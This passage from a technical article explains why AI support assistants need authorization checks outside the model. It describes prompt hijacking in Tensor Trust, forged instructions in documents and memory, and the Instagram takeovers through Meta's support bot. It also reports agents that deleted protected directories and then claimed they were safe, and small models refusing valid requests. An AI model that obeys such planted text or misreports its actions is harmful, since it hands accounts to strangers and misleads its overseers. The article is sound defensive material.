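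The assistant's own account is also shared, because it acts for every customer. Google considers such an account suitable only when all users have the same level of access, unless the developer adds other controls. Outside systems record every action as the assistant's, so Google advises developers to keep logs that connect each action to a user.

### Jobs that run when nobody is logged in

Suppose customer 1042 asks the assistant to cancel an order on Friday if it hasn't shipped by then. On Friday there may be no session to read. If the host saved only the text of the request, the model would have to infer whose order it was.

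When the customer sets up the job, the host should instead save the customer's number from the session in a field that the model can't write to. On Friday, the host uses that number and checks the order's owner again. It also checks that the customer's account is still open, because the stored number identifies who created the job but doesn't show what that person is allowed to do now.

A nightly stock report isn't run for a particular customer, so it can run under the assistant's own account. Google recommends narrow permissions for such accounts. If the account can only read stock levels, the job can't issue a refund, whatever the model writes.

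Code written for live chats may mishandle a missing user identity. LangChain can supply the authenticated user through the `server_info` field, but this field is empty when the tool runs outside LangChain's Agent Server, as it may during testing. A sample in Google's documentation compares the user ID in a tool call with the one in the session. If both IDs are missing, the Python version treats them as a match and the check passes, while the Go version blocks the call.

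### Agents that call other agents

When a main agent uses sub-agents, authority has to pass along a chain of programs, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker might target any of them.

In the shop, the main agent might send a refund agent the message "Customer 1043 wants a refund for order 7781." If the refund agent takes the customer's identity from that sentence, the shop is relying on a model-written identity again, even though no tool has a `customer_id` argument. The host should pass the customer number directly from the session to the refund agent's tools. Microsoft's framework does this automatically in Python when one agent uses another as a tool.

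The host also needs to store the number separately for each request. A sample in an older version of Microsoft's *Runtime Context* keeps the user ID and access token in one object that all calls share. That works for a demonstration that handles one request at a time, but on a server with two customers online, one request could overwrite the other's identity before the tool reads it.

Limits on the task can get lost in the same way as the user's identity. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks a main agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains text asking for a payment. The main agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user authorized only reading, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The host could have prevented this by storing "read only" alongside the user's number and having the payment tool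 check it. If the sub-agent runs on another company's server, that server can't read the host's session, so the host must send the identity and the limit in a delegated token that the server can verify.

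## When the model announces that a user is verified or has agreed

A backend may take the customer's number from the session and still rely on the model's output to decide whether that customer has passed a security check or agreed to a charge. That output is a verdict, and it becomes a credential when the backend acts on it without checking any other record.

The verdict might be a phrase in the model's reply that the host searches for, such as "access granted". More often, it is a field in a tool call, such as `identity_verified=true`. The tool call itself can also be the verdict, for example if the assistant is supposed to follow a shop's script and call `unlock_account` only after checking the customer. Developers can easily miss this form because the call contains no reference to verification.

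### How a verdict replaces a record

In a sound design, "verified" is a state that the authentication service stores after it has checked something, such as a code from the customer's phone. When the backend accepts a verdict, the model's statement takes the place of that record:

```
Checked by the authentication service

  UNVERIFIED --- service accepts the code ----> VERIFIED --> change allowed
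                 and writes a record

Announced by the model

  UNVERIFIED --- model writes ----------------> VERIFIED --> change allowed
                 identity_verified=true
```

The service's record shows which account it checked, in which session, by what method and when. The field `identity_verified=true` contains none of this. The model can write this field even after the service has rejected a code, if the customer gives a plausible reason for the failure.

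### Tensor Trust, a game about a model that guards accounts

In *Tensor Trust*, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) studied a model as a gatekeeper, using an online game that simulated a bank. Each player protected an account with a two-part prompt, and a visitor's text went between the two parts. The prompt told the model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to reply "access granted" only to a visitor who entered the player's secret code. The game saved a code only if entering it produced that reply.

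Other players, who could see neither the prompt nor the code, then typed whatever they liked into the gap. If the model replied "access granted", the attacker took part of the defender's money. Players submitted 46,457 defences and 126,808 attacks, which included 69,906 distinct texts.

Some attackers got the model to reveal the code and then entered it. Others used what Toyer and colleagues call prompt hijacking, getting the model to write the phrase without the code. Hijacking shows the weakness of relying on the model's verdict most clearly, because the game opened the account even though nobody had entered its code.

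To compare models, the researchers assembled 775 hijacking attacks, each paired with a defence. They kept only attacks that had fooled at least two of three reference models, so these attacks were more effective than a typical player's. They also measured how often each model accepted the right code, since a model that refused everyone would resist every attack and be useless. These are the results for five models outside the reference group:

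| Model | Attacks resisted | Correct codes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.3% | 81.7% |
| Claude 2 | 53.1% | 52.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 45.4% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.1% | 63.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.1% | 19.1% |

GPT-4 did best, but about one in six attacks succeeded against it, and it rejected nearly one in five correct codes. The smallest Llama model resisted many attacks partly because it refused many other requests too. It once rejected an access code on the grounds that denying someone access because of their answer to a question would be unethical.

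Deciding whether a model had granted access took some care. The game required a reply containing only the words "access granted", but Llama models often added a lecture about using access responsibly. The researchers therefore allowed text after the phrase in the benchmark. *IHEval* (2025), a later benchmark, recorded a model that refused access but quoted the phrase while explaining when it would use it. A host that searched the whole reply for "access granted" would have opened the account even though the model had refused.

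### Later tests of passwords and permissions

Newer models resist these attacks much better. OpenAI (2025) reported in August that its own o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 all scored perfectly at protecting a password in tests based on Tensor Trust. In a harder test of the same kind, Opus 4 recognized an attempt to extract a code and reasoned that it should reveal nothing, but then printed the code while explaining that the visitor's text didn't match it.

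*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, which outrank text from tools. During training, another model kept revising its attacks against the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and Python code scored the replies. Training raised the share of Tensor Trust attacks that the model resisted from 76% to 91% when the defence was in the developer's message. Its success rate against people who adapted their attacks to it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

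The training method in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also achieved a rate of about 91%, on 1,346 Tensor Trust attacks. Across the study's eight runs, 90.2% of the failures were cases where the model wrongly wrote "Access Granted". The test contained only attacks, so it favoured models that refuse a lot.

Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, tested both kinds of error. They wrote 500 scenarios in which a model had to reveal a piece of information to anyone who gave the right password and withhold it from everyone else. They made each request directly, and again inside a fixed text that pressed the model to ignore the password rule:

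| Model | Withheld without the password: direct / under pressure | Revealed with the password: direct / under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% / 100% | 83.4% / 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% / 40.4% | 94.8% / 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% / 97.8% | 95.4% / 96.0% |

Under pressure, GPT-4o kept the secret but also refused most people who had the password, while Gemini 2.5 Flash usually revealed the secret. Sam and colleagues scored the answers by exact match, so they may have counted correct paraphrases as failures. They also found that step-by-step reasoning didn't generally help and the written reasoning often contained the secret. An ordinary program can compare two passwords correctly every time with one line of code.

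Companies usually need more than a password check because different employees are allowed to see different things. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) tested models on permissions in an invented organization. One, based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, granted about 26% of the requests it should have denied and denied about 20% of the valid ones. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a benchmark in which GPT-4.1, a larger model, also struggled when several access rules interacted.

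*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test. It tested ten leading models on 135 pairs of office tasks, such as sending a colleague a client's contact list. Both tasks in a pair contained the same request, but only one authorized it. In some pairs, the user's permissions differed. In others, the request appeared in a document written by a verified colleague in one task and an unverified outsider in the other. A model passed only if it carried out the authorized request and held back in the other task.

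| What the model received | Forbidden requests declined | Permitted requests completed | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authorization facts | 40% | 61% | 5.8% |
| Permissions and verified sources | 86% | 63% | 49% |
| The same, with forbidden calls blocked outside the model | 100% | 63% | 63% |

Even when given the facts, the models still carried out about one forbidden request in seven. They also failed to complete more than a third of the permitted ones, often because the data seemed sensitive. Some of those failures happened because the test stopped after five turns. Siu and colleagues ran the models in April and May 2026, and calculated the last row from the earlier results instead of running a real enforcement program.

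### Would a better model or prompt be enough?

Test results give some support to the idea that the problem will shrink as models improve. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's rules, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which hide instructions in emails, web pages or other material. These figures come from OpenAI's test environments, so they don't give the probability of a real break-in.

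Low failure rates protect a product less when attackers can keep trying. If attempts were independent and each direct attack had a 0.05% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 would succeed would be about 39%. For 20 indirect attacks at 3.77% each, it would be about 54%. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers copy whatever works.

A better model also can't make up for missing evidence. When Siu and colleagues withheld the authorization facts, both halves of each pair looked identical to the model, so even a perfect model could only have guessed. The shop's assistant has the same problem when someone types "I am customer 1043", because the sentence looks the same whoever wrote it. Training on an instruction hierarchy doesn't solve this, because it teaches a model whose instructions to follow, and the sentence is a factual claim rather than an instruction.

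If the authentication service has verified customer 1043, the host's own code can read that result and apply it without error. Giving the model this missing fact and asking it whether the customer is verified would only add a chance of failure. Siu and colleagues make the same point about permission lists, which ordinary code can look up. They consider it harder to block requests that come from an untrusted document, because the code would need to know which text caused the tool call.

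Better models still make a product more useful, since no outside check can make a model complete a permitted request. It is also safe to let a model stop an action it flags as suspicious, because a mistaken refusal usually just delays the customer, while a mistaken approval can cause someone to lose their account.

### The Instagram account takeovers

In March 2026, Meta announced that it was bringing AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. The assistant would be able to reset passwords and do other account maintenance, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the takeovers. Recovering a locked Instagram account could previously take weeks.

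Attackers used the assistant to take over other people's accounts. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on April 17 and which Meta discovered on May 31. Victims included the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the US Space Force's chief master sergeant. Hackers also defaced the Obama White House's dormant account, but Meta disputes that they used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

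Reporters described how hackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI chatbot. Krebs on Security described a video the hackers released, in which the attacker connected through a network address near the account owner's home, asked for a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. The attacker then told the assistant to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker used it to set a new password. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* reports that TechCrunch confirmed the mailbox shown in the video had received a code.

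The location seems to have mattered because Meta treated it as a sign of ownership, according to MacRumors (2026). Meta sometimes also asked for a selfie, and attackers used AI to get past that check.

Meta gave a different explanation in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general. Users who were locked out could ask the support tool to send a reset link to their email address. Meta writes that the tool "functioned as intended" but that a bug "in a separate code path" kept the system from properly checking whether the address matched the one on the account. When someone gave an address that didn't match, the system sent the link there instead of rejecting the request.

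Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone, limited the damage because resetting a password did not remove that requirement. According to Meta, an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers also said their method failed against accounts with any form of it.

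Meta's figure of 20,225 counts users whose passwords the tool had reset, who had no two-factor authentication and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. Meta calls it an upper bound because some of these users may have reset their own passwords. The figure excludes anyone whose password an attacker reset but whose second factor blocked the attacker.

Meta says it took these steps on the day it discovered the attacks:

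- It disabled the support tool and removed the vulnerable code path.
- It cancelled all reset links that the system had created through that path.

Meta also required the owners of affected accounts to authenticate again before anyone could use those accounts, and told the owners to reset their passwords. It plans to bring the tool back after fixing the check so that the system compares the email address with the account's records before starting any reset. It is also reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

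### What the two explanations mean for design

If the reporters are right, the assistant could add an email address to an account, and the backend required no proof beyond the assistant's request. In that case, the backend was treating the tool call as proof that the person in the chat owned the account. A developer with this problem should stop the model from changing addresses, or have the backend require separate proof before it makes the change. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote that Meta had let the chatbot "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process". He thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection, because the hackers simply asked the chatbot to make the change.

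If Meta is right, the model may have made no mistake. It passed on an address the user had typed, and other code failed to check that address against the account. A stricter prompt would not have fixed that code. The shop's `start_password_reset` function doesn't need this check because it never sends a code to the typed address.

Both explanations could be true, since the assistant may have told the user that it was linking an address while the backend handled the request as a password reset with an unchecked address. Either way, the backend let a stranger reset a password without proving that they owned the account. A support tool can work as its developers intended and still be unsafe if it relies on a check that no other component performs.

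The public record leaves several questions open:

- **Who judged ownership.** Meta's letter does not identify the separate code path or explain how the assistant reached it. It also doesn't say whether an attacker could have used the same path without the assistant.
- **When the attacks began.** Meta gives April 17, but Quartz (2026), citing 404 Media, dates talk of the flaw on Telegram to March.
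- **When they ended.** Meta announced a fix on June 1, but The Next Web reports that more users lost their accounts the next day. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports a claim by some developers that Meta had only removed a button and left the interface behind it open.
- **Whether two-factor authentication always held.** CPO Magazine reports that some victims say the assistant bypassed it, which contradicts both Meta and the hackers.
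- **What the attackers read.** Meta's letter lists private messages and dates of birth among the information they could have seen, but says the company doesn't know what they actually accessed. It did not respond to a request for clarification, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026).

### NIST's rules for recovery codes and new addresses

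NIST's digital identity guidelines, which the US government uses for its own services, cover this situation in detail. They don't bind Instagram, but they make a distinction that would have stopped the attack in either explanation. NIST describes two codes that a service may send by email, and they prove different things:

| Code | Where the service sends it | What a person proves by entering it |
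|---|---|---|
| Recovery code | A recovery address already on the account | That they can read messages at an address the owner registered |
| Confirmation code | A new address that the owner wants to add | That they can read messages at the new address |

According to the reporters, the attacker received a code at their own address and gave it back to the assistant. The code showed that the attacker controlled the new address but didn't connect them to the account, yet the system treated it as a recovery code. To add an address safely, a service has to establish that the person owns both the account and the address.

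NIST forbids email for ordinary out-of-band authentication, in which a service sends a code to the user's device at login, because email has security weaknesses. It exempts recovery codes and confirmation codes from that ban. Both need at least six random digits, as do codes sent to a phone. A stronger option is a recovery code that the user saves in advance, usually on paper. It must have at least 64 random bits, and the service must replace it after use.

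A user may also name trusted people who can receive a recovery code, or repeat an earlier identity check if there was one. NIST allows services to create other methods, such as a conversation with a support agent, but only after a documented risk analysis. For accounts whose owners have never proved their real-world identity, NIST requires a saved code, a code sent to a recovery address or the help of a trusted contact, so a convincing chat would not be enough.

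Every recovery must also trigger a notification to the addresses stored on the account, with instructions for reporting fraud. The shop's backend should send these notifications, because an attacker who can get the assistant to perform a reset might also get it to skip the notification.

### Consent that the model relays

A field such as `user_confirmed=true` has the same weakness as `identity_verified=true`. The customer may be genuine and logged in but may not have agreed to this particular action.

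Suppose the assistant offers customer 1042 express delivery for $15, and the customer replies, "Sounds good, when would it arrive?" The model may treat this as agreement and write:

```
add_delivery(order_id=7790, price=15, user_confirmed=true)
```

The customer may have been interested without having decided. In another conversation, the customer might agree to return a scarf, and the model might then submit the order number of a coat, so the customer's consent is real but applies to a different action.

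A document can also supply false consent, such as a line stating that the customer has already approved a payment. Siu and colleagues tested a related trick by placing false permissions and false source labels in documents. The models acted on them in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 followed 9 of 15 false permissions. False approvals can also remain in an agent's memory and affect later conversations.

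Some developers split an action into two tools, such as `prepare_refund` and `confirm_refund`, and pass a confirmation number from one to the other. This shows that the model called both tools in the right order, but not that the customer saw anything between the calls.

A typed "yes" is better evidence, because the host received it from the customer's own session. But the host needs to know what the customer was answering. If the model wrote the question, it may have described the scarf and then requested a refund for the coat. The host can rely on the answer only if the host itself showed the customer the exact action.

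### Who should write the record

For identity checks, the authentication service should write the record. For consent, the host should write it after the customer has used a confirmation screen that the host controls. The model can start either process but can't complete it:

| Decision | What the model can start | Who writes the record | What the record covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | A request for a code or a new login | The authentication service | One account, session and purpose |
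| New email address | A request to change the address | The authentication service, after checking the owner and the new address | One account and one new address |
| Refund or charge | A pending action | The host, when the customer confirms | One action with fixed values |

A refund with a confirmation screen could work like this:

```
# The model can call this function
def request_refund(order_id, ctx):
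    order = find_own_order(order_id, ctx.customer_id)
    if order is None:
        return "Order not found."
    pending = save_pending(
        customer=ctx.customer_id, session=ctx.session_id,
        action="refund", order=order.id, amount=order.total,
        expires=now() + TEN_MINUTES)
    show_confirmation(pending)
    return "Waiting for the customer to confirm."
```

# Only the confirmation button can reach this function
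def confirm_refund(pending_id, session):
    p = claim_pending(pending_id, session.customer_id, session.id)
    if p is None:
        return "This request is no longer valid."
    return payments.refund(p.order, p.amount)
```

The function `claim_pending` finds the record only if it belongs to this customer and session, has not expired and is unused. It marks the record as used in the same database step, so a double click can't produce two refunds. The payment service then receives the order and amount from the record. To change either value, the model has to start again, and the customer sees a new screen.

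The screen should show the order, the amount and the destination of the money, all taken from the record. The host should display it outside the model's messages and leave out any summary by the model, because the summary might be wrong. The unwanted refund of customer 1042's coat passed every check on the token, but this screen would have given the customer a chance to stop it.

The button has to send an ordinary request with the customer's session, and the shop has to protect that request against forgery by other websites. Scripts in the model's replies must not be able to press the button, which is another reason to display those replies as plain text. An assistant that controls the customer's browser could press the button itself, so the shop can require approval on a separate device or with a passkey, a login key that the customer unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN.

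People also approve things without reading them. NIST no longer accepts a login method in which users compare two codes and press a button to approve, because attackers had sent people so many requests that some approved one just to end the interruptions. NIST now requires the user to transfer a code between the device and the login page, which takes more attention. Agreeing to a refund is different from logging in, but customers can also tire of confirmation screens. The shop should reserve confirmation screens for actions that matter, limit how many the assistant can trigger, and require a new login for the largest payments.

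An identity check follows the same pattern. If customer 1042 wants to change the email address on their account, the assistant can open the shop's security page. The authentication service then requires a new login with a second factor, sends a confirmation code to the new address and sends a notice to the old one. The function that changes the address looks up the service's record of these checks and has no `identity_verified` argument for the model to fill in.

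A customer who has lost their password, email address and phone may be unable to pass any automatic check. The assistant can explain the options and open a case, but it should not decide that the customer's story is good enough. The shop can offer recovery through a saved code or a trusted contact, or have trained staff review the case. NIST acknowledges that recovery may involve long waits, and a wait gives the real owner time to respond to the notification.

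## Checking every call outside the model

Reading the customer's number from the session, checking who owns an order and waiting for a confirmation all follow the same pattern. The model proposes an action, and an ordinary program decides whether to carry it out, using facts that the model can't write. For a refund, the program can find those facts here:

| Question | Where the program finds the answer |
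|---|---|
| Who is asking? | The session |
| Who owns the order? | The orders table |
| How much has the shop already refunded? | The payment service's records |
| Did the customer agree? | The record that the host wrote after the confirmation screen |

The model supplies only the order number, so a hidden instruction that changes the number still can't change who owns the order. The program has to run before every call that changes something or reveals private data, because an attacker needs only one unguarded tool.

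### Exposing a tool, validating types and authorizing a call

Suppose the model writes `refund_order(order_id=7781)` in customer 1042's chat. Three different controls might examine that call:

| Control | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool exposure | May this assistant request refunds at all? | Yes |
| Type validation | Is 7781 an integer? | Yes |
| Per-call authorization | May customer 1042 refund order 7781? | No |

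Tool exposure and type validation don't depend on the customer, so a call that passes them in one chat passes them in every chat. Only per-call authorization can deny customer 1042 access to order 7781 while allowing customer 1043 to access it. Mellafe Zuvic calls tool exposure "capability gating" and argues that common toolkits use it as if it were authorization.

### Three toolkits that leave the values unchecked

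To support that argument, Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of the agent frameworks LangChain, its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex, as well as the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit found that none of them had a fixed check, switched on by default, that examines a call's actual values before the tool runs and refuses the call if anything is wrong.

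- LangChain and LangGraph find the tool by name, usually validate the form of its arguments, and run it. Developers can add a step in which a person approves the call, but they have to set it up themselves.
- LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists, then passes it whatever arguments the model wrote.
- Stripe's toolkit restricts the agent to a list of actions and to the permissions of its Stripe key. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and payment that the model chose.

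Mellafe Zuvic also ran a demonstration with real LangChain tools connected to a simulated merchant system. A scripted model output contained a call to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain's normal code made the change. Because the output was scripted, the demonstration doesn't measure how often a model would write such a call. The audit covered particular versions of public code, so it can't rule out further checks inside Stripe's hosted service. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't describe the missing check as a vulnerability in the toolkits, because their design leaves authorization to the developer.

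A separate test measured how often 27 models attempted such calls when hidden text presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. The average attempt rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models, of the kind a company might choose for a busy support chat, and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. Individual rates ranged from 0.000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 1.000 for GPT-4o mini. In a paired comparison of wording, GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28% of trials when the hidden request was crude and in all trials when it seemed to belong to the task.

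These were attempts in a sandbox, not break-ins, and one researcher wrote all the scenarios. They still suggest that a shop that switches to a cheaper model could see many more unauthorized calls. A check outside the model would refuse the extra calls, so the shop wouldn't pay more wrong refunds.

### A refund through ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's own check, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools. In simplified form, it works like this:

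```
def decide(call, context, policy):
    try:
        rule = policy.get(call.name)
        if rule is None:
            return DENY                      # scope
        for field, allowed in rule.allowed_values.items():
            if call.args[field] not in allowed:
                return DENY                  # allowed values
        if rule.handles_money:
            amount = call.args[rule.amount_field]
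            if not (is_finite(amount) and 0 <= amount <= rule.ceiling):
                return DENY                  # money ceiling
        if rule.needs_key and not context.idempotency_key:
            return DENY                      # idempotency
        return ALLOW
    except Exception:
        return DENY                          # any error
```

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a payment service recognize a repeated request and avoid paying twice. ScopeGate checks only that the host has supplied one, so the payment service still has to reject a key it has already processed.

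Suppose the shop allows partial refunds, so the model writes an amount as well as an order number. When customer 1042's chat begins, the host looks up that customer's orders and finds only the coat, order 7790. It sets the allowed order numbers to {7790} and the ceiling to $200. ScopeGate then gives these results:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `delete_order(order_id=7790)` | Denied, because the policy doesn't list this tool |
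| `refund_order(order_id=7781, amount=60)` | Denied, because 7781 isn't an allowed value |
| `refund_order(order_id=7790, amount=5000)` | Denied, because the amount is over the ceiling |
| `refund_order(order_id=7790, amount=120)`, no key | Denied, because a retry could pay twice |
| `refund_order(order_id=7790, amount=120)`, with a key | Allowed |

The check denies calls by default, so a tool without a rule doesn't run. It also denies a call if an error occurs during the check.

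The function checks each value separately, so if the coat cost $120, a $200 refund would still pass because the order number is allowed and the amount is under the ceiling. The shop has to compare the amount with the order's price, or take the amount from the order record so that the model doesn't write it.

### Bypass tests and a bug with NaN

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 fixed ways around the check, including changes of letter case, invisible characters, look-alike letters, misspelled tool names, arguments of the wrong type and odd amounts. ScopeGate allowed none of them. Then a model, GLM-5.2, attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized calls the model made. The other rounds produced nine malformed calls and two harmless ones, and ScopeGate allowed the harmless ones. It also allowed all ten calls in a separate test of legitimate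 requests. These tests are too small to rule out a rare failure.

The fixed tests found a bug in an earlier prototype. Computers use the value NaN, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero, and any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. The prototype refused a call if the amount was greater than the ceiling, so a call with NaN as the amount went through. The corrected check requires a finite number between zero and the ceiling, so it refuses NaN.

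Defining what counts as a valid value and refusing everything else is generally safer than listing the bad values, because the programmer may miss some.

### Keeping the model out of the policy

ScopeGate depends on a rule that no part of its policy may come from model output, directly or indirectly. Suppose the shop's assistant reads emails from suppliers and adds their bank accounts to the list of approved payees. An attacker could then get their own account added by sending an email, and a later payment to it would pass every check. Mellafe Zuvic applies the rule to the first draft of the policy, to values loaded at the start of a session and to later updates.

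The rule matters most for values that go into the policy without human review. A strict reading would also stop a developer from asking a coding assistant to draft a list of allowed tools, which seems excessive if a person reviews every line.

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, measured what happens when an agent's own model writes the rules. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks in which some of the data contains hidden instructions. One of the defences they tested, Progent, asks the model to write a policy for each request and to update it after each tool call. They ran it with 15 open-weight models, most of them small:

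| | No defence | Policy written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, out of 13,935 | 2,322 | 676 |
| Tasks completed when there was no attack | 59.4% | 43.8% |

The policies stopped most of the attacks but let some through on 14 of the 15 models. They were also sometimes too strict, which prevented some tasks from being completed. Larger models didn't write more reliable policies. In the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, since the larger models also followed hidden instructions more often. The biggest model tested had 35 billion parameters, so today's leading models might do better, but a shop still couldn't know in advance which generated policies contained mistakes.

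### One set of trials, three failure rates

A check on values also has to determine what a call would do, and comparing text is not always enough. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, encountered this problem when counting how often models obeyed forged instructions. The October 2026 version of the study withdraws the main conclusions of an earlier version, partly because of how that version scored the models' answers.

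In the main experiment, an agent managed files and could read records from a stored memory. One record told it to preserve the directory `/workspace/project`. Another, forged by the attacker, claimed authority to order a cleanup. Leong tried 50 versions of the forged record on 29 hosted models, which produced 14,294 valid trials. The forged records didn't name a directory, so the model had to choose what to delete. It usually chose the parent directory, `/workspace`.

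Whether that counts as a failure depends on the scoring rule:

| Directory in the delete call | Names the protected path | Covers the protected path | Any deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/workspace/project` | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| `/workspace` | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts |
| `/tmp` | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |
| **Average rate across models** | **1.21%** | **12.9%** | **20.2%** |

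Leong fixed the narrowest rule before collecting any data and chose the middle one afterwards, which normally makes a result less trustworthy. But the narrowest rule misses most of the harm, because deleting a directory usually deletes everything in it. The 12.9% figure comes closest to measuring what the preservation record was meant to prevent. The file system was simulated, so the figure doesn't count real lost files, and the models were those that happened to be available. The models also varied a great deal. By the middle rule, eight of the 29 never deleted the protected directory, while 13 deleted it in more than 5% of trials.

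The models' own reports could not replace checking the path. Two other models judged 1,647 replies from trials in which the agent had tried to delete a parent directory. In 62% of the replies, the agent reported a deletion and stated or implied that the protected directory was safe.

Wording made a large difference here as well. In one test, GPT-5.5 never obeyed a forged notice full of markers such as "SYSTEM-ROOT", but it deleted the files in 84% of trials when a calm note that claimed no authority asked for routine maintenance. A developer who tested only the forged notice would have concluded that the model was safe.

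### Signed records and capability tokens

Leong then tested two checks outside the model. The first controls what enters the context. Every program that may write to the agent's memory signs its records with a secret key, using the same method as the JSON Web Token for customer 1042. The host verifies each signature, drops any record that fails, and shows the rest to the model.

The second check controls what the agent can do. Before the host calls the model, it may issue a capability token, a signed permission that expires and covers one kind of action on a limited set of objects, such as deleting files under `/workspace/temp`. The model never sees the token. When the model requests a deletion, the host compares the path in the request with the token's scope. In the shop, the token would permit a refund only for order 7790.

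The test consisted of 1,350 trials in a sandbox with real files, divided evenly among GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| What the host received | What happened |
|---|---|
| A forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned record | The host rejected all 750 |
| A deletion request from a signed but malicious record, with no token issued | The host refused all 123 attempts |
| A deletion request aimed outside the token's scope | The host refused all 83 attempts |
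| A malicious record asking for a deletion inside the token's scope | The agent deleted files in 31 of 42 trials |

The 750 rejections are limited evidence of security, because the host rejected those records before calling any model, and code that compares signatures correctly will always reject a bad one. Leong describes this as a test of whether the code works, not of how well it resists a determined attacker.

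Of the 83 requests aimed outside the token's scope, 34 used a path that began with `/workspace/temp` but went through a symbolic link, a directory entry that points to another location. A check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34. Leong's host first worked out where each link led and refused them.

Another test found a flaw much like ScopeGate's NaN bug. The host rejected records more than 300 seconds old, but a record dated ten minutes in the future had a negative age, so it passed. Only someone with the signing key could have exploited this, and Leong fixed it.

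In the 42 trials in the last row, neither check had failed. A trusted program had read a document from outside, signed its contents, including the attacker's request, and stored them. The signature was valid, but it showed only who had stored the record, not whether the text should be followed as an instruction. The token was also valid, since the deletion fell within its scope. Leong concludes that stopping such requests requires judging what the text means, which signatures can't do.

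### CaMeL and the origin of each value

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, approaches that problem by recording where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it divides the work:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails, web pages or other outside data. It writes a short program for the task in a restricted form of Python.
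2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. That model can return a value, such as a date or a name, but can't call any tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
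5. Before each tool call, a policy function written by developers examines the labels on the arguments and allows or denies the call.

If the shop used CaMeL, the planning model would write its program before the assistant opened the coat's washing instructions, with their hidden refund request:

```
page   = read_page("coat care")
answer = ask_quarantined_model("How do I wash this coat?", page)
show(answer)
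```

The program contains no refund, and the hidden text can't add one. At worst, it can make the answer wrong.

The labels matter when the program does include a refund. If customer 1042 writes "refund the order in my latest email", the program will look more like this:

```
email = read_latest_email()
order = ask_quarantined_model("What is the order number?", email)
refund_order(order)
```

Anyone can send customer 1042 an email, so the order number is labeled untrusted. A policy that accepts only order numbers typed by the customer will deny the refund. This stops an attacker, but also blocks a customer who meant what they wrote.

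CaMeL can't replace the ownership check, because it treats the user as trusted. The two checks catch different mistakes:

| Refund requested in customer 1042's chat | Ownership check | Origin check |
|---|---|---|
| Order 7781, which customer 1042 typed | Denies | Allows |
| Order 7790, taken from an attacker's email | Allows | Denies |
| Order 7790, which customer 1042 typed | Allows | Allows |

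A support assistant that reads outside text has reason to use both the ownership check, which protects other customers from customer 1042, and the origin check, which protects customer 1042 from strangers.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in benchmarks. In Xu and colleagues' tests, only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. But it also completes fewer legitimate tasks, because the planning model has to write its program without seeing the data and because the policies then refuse some of the program's calls.

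Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured the cost of planning alone, because they ran CaMeL without any policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured the cost of the policies by running CaMeL with and without them on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Xu and colleagues measured both costs together. None of these figures involves an attack:

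| Study | Models | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
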